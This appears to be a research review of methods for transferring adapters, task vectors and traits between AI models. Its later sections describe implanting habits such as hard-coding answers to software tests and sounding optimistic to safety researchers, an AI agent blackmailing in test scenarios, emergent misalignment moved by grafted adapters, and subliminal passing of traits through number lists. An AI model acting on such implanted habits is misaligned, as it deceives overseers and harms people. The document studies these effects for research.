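ΔW_t = U_tU_tᵀ ΔW_s V_tV_tᵀ

A projection can remove part of an update but cannot rotate it. For a full-rank square matrix, U_tU_tᵀ and V_tV_tᵀ are identity matrices, so the adapter is copied unchanged. The method should therefore work only when the two models already use nearly the same coordinates.

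Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved adapters from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 to two of its derivatives, one of them a pruned and distilled version. They also moved adapters from the larger SDXL to two related models, including its distilled version SSD-1B. The models in each pair are close to being checkpoints of one model. On the paper's measure of transfer cost, which runs from 0 to 1, pairs within a family scored below 0.5 and pairs across the two families scored higher. The researchers left transfer between families to future work.

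On a standard score for image quality, the moved adapters mostly came within about 5% of adapters trained directly on the target. But that score is a poor test of whether the style moved. In results the same group published later, SSD-1B scored higher on origami prompts without any adapter (0.271) than with an origami adapter trained directly on it (0.244).

The later method, ProLoRA, handles ordinary LoRA adapters. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* that an ordinary adapter can act in the null space of W, the directions that W does not use. They split the adapter into a part inside the directions W uses and a part outside them, and project each part onto the corresponding directions in the target.

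They also used a better measure, the distance in style between images made with the moved adapter and images made with a directly trained one. Comparing this with the distance when the target has no adapter gives something close to recovered lift. In the two derivatives of Stable Diffusion v1.5, moving the adapter closed 27% to 68% of the distance for three styles. But a small style distance doesn't guarantee good images. A rank-1 adapter for a blue-fire style had the smallest distance of the three ranks tested, yet its image quality score was 0.126, compared with 0.265 for direct training.

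*Cross-LoRA* is more ambitious, since it moves adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It keeps the 320 largest terms of each weight matrix's singular value decomposition and finds the matrix P that brings PU_s closest to U_t, where U_s and U_t contain the source and target models' left singular vectors. P = U_tU_sᵀ makes the match exact, so the alignment pairs terms by their size rank. Terms of the same rank don't necessarily have the same function in both models.

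*LoRA-X* provides some evidence that pairing terms by size can fail even between closely related models. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues copied the changes term by term from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to its distilled version, the image quality score was 0.124, compared with 0.307 for their projection. Between SDXL and SSD-1B, the choice of method made almost no difference. The formula printed for *Cross-LoRA*'s last step works only for matrices of equal shape, but the four models have different widths, so it is unclear exactly what the method computes.

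*Cross-LoRA* justifies keeping 320 terms by noting that they hold over 99% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values) in W. But the adapter need not lie along W's largest directions. For an origami adapter moved to SSD-1B, leaving out the null-space part raised the style distance from 0.0245 to 0.1344. *DART* (2026), which adapts LoRA updates for fast video generators, notes more generally that preserving an update's rank or energy does not show that its effect survives.

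The results are hard to judge because direct training hardly helped either. This table gives the average change in accuracy across the four target models, in percentage points.

| Test | Adapter trained directly | Adapter moved by Cross-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | +1.54 | +1.60 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts and common sense) | +0.30 | +0.05 |
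| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | +1.42 | +0.03 |

The moved adapters achieved a bit more than half the gain of direct training, and nearly four fifths of their gain came from ARC-Challenge in two models. ARC-Challenge has about 1,000 questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and some of this gain may be due to chance. The failure on HellaSwag is clearer because that test is much larger. In four of the 16 comparisons, the moved adapter left the score unchanged, which suggests that the projection had removed most of the update.

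*Cross-LoRA* concludes that transfer works better between similar architectures, and attributes its weak results with Gemma to differences in attention and activation functions. However, transferring from Gemma-2-2B to LLaMA-3.2-3B gave a relative gain of 2.63%, more than the 1.66% from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose design is closer to Llama's.

### Matching the update's effect

Rinaldi and colleagues align activations instead of weights. Their method, THESEUS, therefore needs example inputs, but no gradient training on the target.

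Consider one layer that turns an input x into an output y. The source's update τ_A changes the output by τ_A x. This change has no direct equivalent in the target, where the axes are different and the vectors may be longer. So Rinaldi and colleagues compare it with the layer's own original outputs. For every pair of tokens i and j, they take the dot product between the change at token i and the original output at token j:

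g_ij = y_jᵀ τ_A x_i

These numbers form a grid with one row and one column per token, so its size doesn't depend on the model's width. The aim is to find an update τ_B that produces the same grid in the target model.

They then fit two Procrustes maps, so that T_in x approximates the target's input to the layer and T_out y approximates its output. When the target is at least as wide as the source, the maps preserve lengths and angles, which means TᵀT = I for each. Substituting them into the target's grid gives:

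(T_out y_j)ᵀ τ_B (T_in x_i) = y_jᵀ (T_outᵀ τ_B T_in) x_i

This matches the source's grid if T_outᵀ τ_B T_in = τ_A. Because TᵀT = I, the following update satisfies the condition:

τ_B = T_out τ_A T_inᵀ

Read from right to left, the rule converts an input from the target's coordinates to the source's, applies the source's update, and converts the resulting change back. For a rank-1 update, this is the same as rotating a and b separately, as above.

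The main test used the same eight image-recognition tasks and the same wider vision model on which zero-padded task vectors had failed. The target's average accuracy was 58.76% before the transfer and 66.60% after it, with two batches of 32 images to fit the maps. Direct fine-tuning reached 90.39%, so the recovered lift was:

(66.60 − 58.76) / (90.39 − 58.76) = 7.84 / 31.63 ≈ 25%

With 50 batches, it was 34%. Restricting the maps to rotations was important, because an unrestricted least-squares solution fitted on the same two batches greatly amplified directions that the images barely covered, which lowered accuracy to 52.25%. THESEUS still needs some data from the task, since Rinaldi and colleagues took the images from each task's training set and used labelled examples to choose the strength of the update.

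The recovered lift differs greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the lift for each task in three transfers, all with ten batches: to the wider model, from that wider model to a narrower one, and to a model that is both deeper and wider.

| Task | Classes | To wider | To narrower | To deeper and wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 41% | 76% | 65% |
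| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 31% | 36% | 27% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 24% | 33% | 37% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 18% | 16% | 29% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 45 | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| SUN397 (everyday scenes) | 397 | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Cars (makes and models) | 196 | 13% | 5% | 5% |

Tasks with few classes generally transferred better. This would fit the complexity hypothesis if telling 397 kinds of scene apart depends on more parts of the model than telling ten digits apart, but nobody has counted those parts. The Cars result is also weak evidence, because direct training added less than 4 points in each case.

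A simpler explanation is the number of images per class. Ten batches contain 320 images, which is 32 per class for MNIST but less than one per class for SUN397. When Rinaldi and colleagues instead used 20 images of every class for the wider model, the lift rose to 43% for SUN397 and 31% for Cars, compared with 33% for EuroSAT. Most of the pattern in that pair therefore seems to come from how well the maps fit.

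The same change barely helped in the narrower model, where SUN397 reached 13% and Cars 6%. That model has fewer dimensions than the source, so the map has to discard part of the update. This loss may do the most harm on tasks with many fine distinctions.

A fourth transfer, between models of identical shape, had a higher average lift of 47% with 20 images per class, but its Cars result is odd. The target scored 88.8–88.9% however many images the researchers used, which is above direct fine-tuning (88.1%) and almost exactly the source model's score without any update. I would be cautious about the other figures for that pair too.

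A source model can perform poorly and still provide a useful update. To match the deeper target, Rinaldi and colleagues expanded the source from 12 layers to 24 by inserting averages of neighbouring layers, and its accuracy fell to 8.5%. The task vectors they calculated from this expanded model still recovered 32% of the lift on average.

They also moved updates between the text encoders of two T5 language models, for five tasks that mostly ask whether one sentence follows from another. The moved updates recovered 65–73% of the lift when the researchers trained a new classifier on top of the target, but only 22–34% when they reused the source's classifier. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the baseline used a random classifier and part of the gain could come from the source's classifier alone.

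A transferred update can also give further training a head start. In the vision experiments, a target model that started with the transferred update performed as well after 50 training steps as the ordinary model did after 150. *GRAFT* relies on a similar head start when a new model has to learn a new task.

### Relearning the task on the target

Another approach is to train a new adapter on answers produced with the old one. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) does this for companies that run many customers' adapters but cannot keep the customers' data. The target model generates questions from five real examples, the old model answers them using its adapter, and a new adapter for the target model is trained on those answers.

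The practice questions have to resemble the original ones, so while the original data is still available, Wang and colleagues train a filter to distinguish real questions from synthetic ones. Later they keep only the synthetic questions that the filter classifies as real. On 27 reasoning tasks moved from Llama-2-7b to Llama-2-13b, average accuracy was 43.4%, up from 37.9% for the unmodified target. It was 42.0% without the filter and 37.3% with random Wikipedia text instead of practice questions. Because this method is distillation, the results are not evidence that the old adapter is portable.

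PorTAL, from Ramp Labs, is a mixture of transfer and training. It represents each task by a code of 256 numbers. A shared network, the decoder, turns the code into low-rank matrices of a standard width, Â and B̂, for every layer. Two linear maps then fit them to a particular model:

A = Â P_in,  B = P_out B̂

Ramp Labs trained the codes and the decoder on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B using 14 multiple-choice tests. For a new model, they froze both and trained only the maps and a short code for each layer, on up to 2,000 labelled examples per task.

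| Qwen3-8B with | Average score | Recovered lift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.667 | 0% | 84% |
| Cross-LoRA, as rebuilt by Ramp Labs | 0.685 | 14% | 86% |
| PorTAL, all parts trained on Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 92% | 99% |
| PorTAL, codes and decoder from smaller models | 0.792 | 98% | 99.6% |
| LoRA trained directly | 0.795 | 100% | 100% |

The rebuilt Cross-LoRA retained 86%, but the unmodified model already reached 84%, so the transfer gained only 0.018 out of a possible 0.128. PorTAL recovered 94% of the possible gain on Gemma-3-4B, which comes from a different developer.

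All these figures come from the company's report on its own method, and the comparison with Cross-LoRA is uneven. PorTAL learned from thousands of labelled answers on the target, while methods like Cross-LoRA do no training there. Ramp Labs' version of Cross-LoRA also aligned activations, whereas the original aligns weights.

More importantly, the 98% does not show how much the transferred parts contributed. Training everything on Qwen3-8B itself worked almost as well, so the maps might have learned the tasks mostly from the new examples. The obvious control is to train the same maps with a frozen random decoder and frozen random codes, but the report does not include it.

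PorTAL needed only about 500 examples per task to reach the accuracy that separate LoRA adapters reached with about 1,000, which is better evidence that something carried over. But PorTAL trained its maps on all 14 tasks together, so each task could benefit from the other tasks' examples, while each LoRA adapter had only its own.

Ten of the 14 tasks recovered roughly 80–110% of the lift. The ones that lagged were OpenBookQA (42%), HellaSwag (61%) and WinoGrande (57%), which tests what a pronoun refers to. Cross-LoRA's moved adapters also fell furthest short of direct training on OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, which might mean these tasks are hard to move. Ramp Labs instead suggests that the most unusual tasks do worse because all 14 compete to shape the shared decoder. Doubling the adapter's rank only changed which task did badly.

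### Style, subjects and skills

Adapters for style and format might move better than adapters for knowledge or skills, since a style may only require the target model to favour outputs it can already produce. No study seems to have compared the two kinds using the same method and measure.

The closest example is ProLoRA's transfer of several kinds of adapter from SDXL to SSD-1B. Each subject adapter lets the generator depict one particular thing, such as a specific dog or backpack. This table gives the share of the directly trained adapter's effect that the transferred adapter kept.

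| Adapter | Measure | Plain copy | ProLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origami style | Style distance | 31% | 90% |
| Particular subjects | Image similarity (DINOv2) | 66% | 80% |
| Particular subjects | Image similarity (CLIP) | 88% | 96% |

Style has no clear advantage here, although the measures are too different for a close comparison. SSD-1B presumably could not have drawn that specific backpack without the adapter, so the adapter did supply something, but this was a detail added to a model that could already draw backpacks. ProLoRA also moved an adapter that lets the generator make an image in four steps. The moved adapter had a quality score of 0.315, against 0.329 for one trained directly, but there is no score without an adapter for comparison.

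For language models, Trans-LoRA covers the widest range of tasks. Its transferred adapters raised the unmodified target's accuracy by 5.6–7.7 points on the reasoning tasks, 2.6–12.1 on short Python programs, 1.0–3.9 on school mathematics and only 0.7–1.4 on MMLU, a set of 57 knowledge tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge depends more on a model's initial training than on fine-tuning. That is plausible, but they did not train adapters directly on the targets to see whether the gain on MMLU would be just as small.

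The old models were also poor sources of knowledge. With their adapters, they scored 42–46% on MMLU, while the unmodified targets scored 54–60%. They trailed Gemma-7b by even more in mathematics, yet Gemma improved. It probably learned more from their answers about the form an answer should take than about mathematics.

Differences between the models could easily hide a real difference between kinds of adapter. The style and subject results come from image generators and their close derivatives, where even copying an adapter unchanged partly works. Most of the evidence on knowledge and skills comes from models that differ in size or come from different developers. Skill adapters may look harder to move only because researchers have tried to move them between less similar models.

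## Moving beliefs, values and habits between closely related models

An adapter can usually be moved between checkpoints of one model without an alignment map, because the checkpoints' coordinates are similar enough. Researchers can therefore train the same behaviour into an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, add each adapter to the finished chat model and compare the results. This varies the distance between the source checkpoint and the chat model while keeping the behaviour fixed, which is hard to do between model families.

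A base model's initial training, called pre-training, often ends with a shorter stage on selected text, called mid-training. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning.

### Grafting

Researchers sometimes want a model to hold a particular belief or value so that they can study how it behaves. A common method is synthetic document fine-tuning. They invent some facts, have a language model write thousands of articles and reports that take those facts for granted, and train the model on these documents as ordinary text. Ideally, this training would come before post-training, but then they would have to repeat post-training every time they changed the documents, so they usually train the finished chat model instead.

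Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose an alternative called grafting. They train an adapter Δ on the base model and add it unchanged to the chat model:

θ(grafted) = θ(chat) + αΔ

The strength α is normally 1, in which case the right-hand side equals:

θ(base) + Δ + (θ(chat) − θ(base))

The grafted model is therefore the base model plus two task vectors, one from the documents and one from post-training. Grafting leaves out any interaction between the two. In real mid-training, post-training starts from a model that has already learned from the documents, and it could strengthen or erase what the model learned.

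Nutter and colleagues compared grafting with direct training of the chat model on four habits: speaking up for animal welfare, sounding optimistic to users who say they are safety researchers at Anthropic, hard-coding answers to software tests, and self-promotion. The documents also mention invented companies and people. To measure belief, the researchers asked the models whether these companies and people were real or fictional and recorded the probability of the answer "real". To measure behaviour, they had a language model grade replies to 200 prompts on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply showed the habit.

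All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the recovered lift. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, come from one training run on the animal welfare habit.

| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Belief | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 104% |
| Qwen3-14B | Behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 80% |
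| Llama-3.3-70B | Belief | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 | 105% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Behaviour | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Belief | 12.6 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 104% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Behaviour | 39.2 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 136% |

In Qwen and Llama, belief moved completely and behaviour only partly.

### Why behaviour lagged behind belief

Connectivity could explain the gap. A model only has to recognise an invented company's name to call the company real. Acting on a concern for animals requires the model to detect that a question about, say, a dinner menu is relevant to that concern, and then to change its reply. This probably involves more of the network, so the complexity hypothesis predicts that the concern will transfer less well.

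The other results fit this explanation poorly. In DeepSeek, the grafted model showed the habit slightly more than the directly trained one. The same happened when Nutter and colleagues retrained all the weights of Qwen3-14B instead of using an adapter, and post-trained the model themselves. The behaviour score rose from 28.6 to 72.4 with grafting and to 65.8 with direct training, so grafting produced 118% of the gain from direct training. If acting on a belief were hard to move because of its connections, it should have lagged in these cases too.

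Grafting transferred belief poorly in OLMo-3-32B-Instruct. It raised the probability the model gave to the invented names being real from 24.4% to 48.3%, while direct training raised it to 92.6%, so grafting achieved 35% of the gain from direct training. When the models answered in their own words, a judge found belief in the invented names in none of the grafted model's answers and in 90% of the directly trained model's. The behaviour scores were much closer, at 42.4 for the grafted model and 57.0 for the directly trained one.

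The belief measure is also easy to satisfy, because recognising a name is a weak form of belief. Scores of 95 and 98 are near the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Researchers at Anthropic used a harder test on a Llama 70B chat model that they had trained directly on synthetic documents. After teaching it that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. They found that models trained this way use implanted facts in their reasoning.

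A second grafting experiment comes closer to that standard. Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B five false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They tested each claim with 50 questions, including open-ended ones and conversations that pressed the model to give it up. The unmodified model scored 9.8, the directly trained one 92.8 and the grafted one 81.8, so grafting produced 87% of the increase that direct training did.

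The format of the training data may also contribute to the difference between the two methods, but it cannot be the only cause, because both used the same plain documents. Documents about how an AI behaves may directly change a chat model's settled way of acting as an assistant. A base model has no settled assistant role, so its adapter may learn the facts without learning to change the assistant's replies.

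Further training on conversations gives this some support. Nutter and colleagues trained both versions of each model on transcripts in which the model hides its habit, some of which also showed the habit. Afterwards, the grafted Llama models trailed the directly trained ones by 2.1 points instead of 32.1, and the grafted Qwen models were 2.4 points ahead. However, this stage trained the chat model itself, so it may have taught the habit afresh instead of bringing out something the graft had carried over.

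Direct training is also a doubtful standard. When Nutter and colleagues put the animal welfare documents into real mid-training and then post-trained the model, its behaviour score was 45.9, far below the 65.8 from direct training. A lift may be low partly because direct training exaggerates the habit.

### Fewer side effects than direct training

Direct training damaged unrelated beliefs much more than grafting did. The directly trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted models and 1% for the unmodified one. Nutter and colleagues call this damage reality drift. They measure it by how much the gap shrinks between a model's belief in real things and its belief in made-up things that the documents never mention.

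They also measured how firmly a model prefers one thing to another. They had it choose between many pairs of items, fitted a probability P that it prefers the first item in each pair, and averaged:

decisiveness = average of |2P − 1|

A model that always makes the same choice scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
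|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Real versus made-up gap | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Real versus made-up gap | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Decisiveness | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

Grafting installs beliefs more weakly than direct training, but that does not fully explain why it does less damage. For the five false claims, Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training early, when the model believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted one. The directly trained model still scored only 33.1 on decisiveness, compared with 60.1 for the grafted model and 65.3 for the unmodified one.

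The habits and documents were the same in both cases, so the side effects depended on the method as well as the behaviour, as with steering. The imported update disturbed the chat model less than an update made for it, whereas a foreign version of a protein should disturb a bacterium more than a native version.

Grafting can also preserve values that post-training would otherwise weaken. Cho and colleagues had mid-trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about good conduct. Nutter and colleagues tested it in a scenario where an AI agent can blackmail someone. After supervised fine-tuning, the model blackmailed in 31.5% of trials, compared with 37% for a control not trained on the documents. Adding the weight update from the document training to the fine-tuned control instead cut the control's rate to 1.2%.

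That is a large effect, but it overstates what the documents would achieve in ordinary development, because the grafted update never went through post-training. The gain also did not clearly extend to honesty. The grafted model lied on about 17 of 75 test questions, the control on 16 and the mid-trained model on 11, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

### The OLMo-3 checkpoint ladder

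OLMo-3 suits experiments on how the distance between models affects transfer, because its developer, Ai2, published checkpoints from every stage of training. *Graft organisms*, a public collection of adapters, includes versions of two habits (animal welfare and optimism towards safety researchers) trained at four points in the history of OLMo-3-7B. The adapter from the end of the first pre-training stage transferred essentially none of the habit to the chat model, while the one from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint worked as well as training the chat model directly. According to the collection's summary, transfer depends on how close the source is to the target.

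In the larger OLMo-3-32B, an adapter from the mid-trained checkpoint matched direct training. The adapter carried values including honesty, ethical caution and calm about being shut down. Each adapter in the collection was trained only once, so some differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise.

The ladder supports the expectation that divergence lowers transfer, but it does not show whether well-connected behaviours decline faster. The two habits would be a good test of this, because the optimism depends on the model recognising what the user claims to be, while the concern for animals does not.

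The source's ability to learn also changes from one checkpoint to the next. If the earliest checkpoint learned little from the documents, its adapter would be weak in any target, even a very similar one. Testing each adapter on its own source would help separate the two explanations. The model's internal axes may also have rotated during later training, as McCann found between distant checkpoints of Pythia.

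Nutter and colleagues built a second ladder from OLMo-3-32B, starting at the mid-trained checkpoint. The Instruct results above came from the adapter trained at that checkpoint. On a sister model trained to reason at length, the behaviour scores were closer, with 51.0 for the same adapter and 55.1 for direct training.

The earliest adapter had by far the smallest side effects. On the final Instruct model it left decisiveness at 63.4, slightly above the unmodified model's 61.3, while adapters from the three post-training checkpoints reduced it to between 31.9 and 44.2. The side effects depended on whether the adapter came from before or after the start of instruction tuning, and did not increase steadily with distance from the target.

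### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on narrowly harmful data can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Emergent misalignment is a highly connected behaviour when measured by side effects, because it affects many kinds of reply.

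Nutter and colleagues tested whether misalignment could be moved from a base model to a chat model. They trained adapters for Qwen3-14B-Base on conversations containing bad medical or risky financial advice, then attached them to the chat model. They asked each model eight harmless questions, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. An answer could count as misaligned only if it was coherent. They did this for three training runs.

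| Training data | Trained directly | Grafted, α = 1 | Grafted, higher strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 15.0% | 0.13% | 15.8% (α = 3) |
| Risky financial advice | 17.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% (α = 2.5) |

At normal strength, the transferred medical adapter produced almost no misalignment, with a lift of about 1%. At three times that strength, the lift was 105%, which matches direct training, and the answers remained mostly coherent. The weak result at normal strength was not due to undertraining. The base model's financial adapter was slightly larger than its directly trained counterpart, and training it for three times as long still produced no misalignment at normal strength.

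A behaviour that seems hard to move may therefore only need to be applied at a higher strength. The habits in the first experiment might have moved better to Llama at a higher α. This does not always work, however. With the five false claims, raising the strength quickly broke both the grafted and the directly trained models.

The result also weakens the format explanation. The medical and financial data were conversations in the format the chat model expects, yet they transferred worse at normal strength than the plain documents. Nutter and colleagues found that only conversational data needed extra strength.

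They conclude that emergent misalignment does not depend on post-training, because the base model already has what it needs to generalise this badly. If so, narrow training switches on a general pattern of bad conduct that the model learned from its pre-training text, which would explain how a small adapter can transfer such a broad behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Related models can also pass on a trait without anyone copying their weights, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In 2025 they told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student became much more likely to say owls when asked for its favourite animal.

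This form of distillation is unusual because the student is trained only on numbers, with no examples of the behaviour. Its own weights have to turn the numbers back into a preference, so the effect is a sensitive test of how much two models have in common.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point helps. A simplified version uses squared error. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait be a small change Δ. If J is the matrix that shows how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η, which moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's, changes its weights by:

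s = ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, regardless of the subject of the training data. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the teacher's Δ may not correspond to any meaningful change in its weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar direction from the numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students no longer picked up the trait. In tests of 16 animals, when the direction for an animal could not make the original model favour it, as with frogs and giraffes, the student did not favour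 it either.

A steering direction has meaningful effects, such as more talk of cats, and accidental ones, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filtering removes the meaningful effects from the data. The accidental effects differ between models, so a student from another family cannot infer the interest in cats from them. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo-3-7B with its own directions made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had written under the same traits.

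Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the role of accidental connections by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect grew 1.9-fold in Gemma 2B and 1.3-fold in Llama-3.1-8B, as expected if traits pass through meaningless quirks that teacher and student share. But they disagree with Blank and colleagues about the mechanism. When the teacher's trait came from a written instruction, they found no sign that the student had learned a steering direction.

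### How much a shared starting point matters

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With a rank-32 adapter, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation) was the same as in training. When the system prompt was empty, it named wolves in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

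Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get it to work with all the weights in the much smaller Pythia-160M. They also ran the most thorough test of whether teacher and student must share a starting point. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

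| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
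| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. The medians overstate the effect in the weaker rows because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights, which the argument from J does not predict. Tang and colleagues describe the last row as a change of architecture, but both models are transformers, so the change is closer to a move between families.

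Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from numbers. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. However, those probabilities also cover the animals' names. Tang and colleagues ran a related test that kept only the teacher's most likely tokens. When they removed the names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The signal that transfers between different models may be mostly the part with an ordinary meaning, such as the animals' names.

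*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes passing on flattery and misalignment by selecting examples from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. The method picks the pairs for which an instruction to show the trait most increases a model's preference for the better-rated answer. Unlike the number lists, this data affected students from different models. The data is ordinary text, so a different model can presumably pick up the same hints.

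These experiments provide little evidence about connectivity, because nearly all the traits are fondness for some animal, tree or colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that, since the teachers always like the animal or object being tested, the student may acquire only the concept and not the preference. For example, a student that had only become more likely to mention owls would pass the usual test.

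*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often becomes more inclined towards traits related to the teacher's, as well as the teacher's own, and that traits fall into clusters. This is some evidence against the idea that the numbers encode traits at random, since we would then not expect similar traits to transfer together. But the student could instead learn one trait from the numbers and develop related ones through its own associations.

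Tang and colleagues also found that passing on a trait and acquiring one are separate abilities. Within a single Pythia training run, they could predict transfer between any two checkpoints well by multiplying a teacher score by a student score and correcting for how close the checkpoints were. Some checkpoints taught well but learned badly. Pythia-160M passed its preference to larger Pythia models but acquired little from them. Similarly, the direction for step-by-step reasoning worked far better when moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B than in reverse. A poor result for one pair of models may therefore come from a source that teaches badly or a target that learns badly, even if the behaviour is easy to move.
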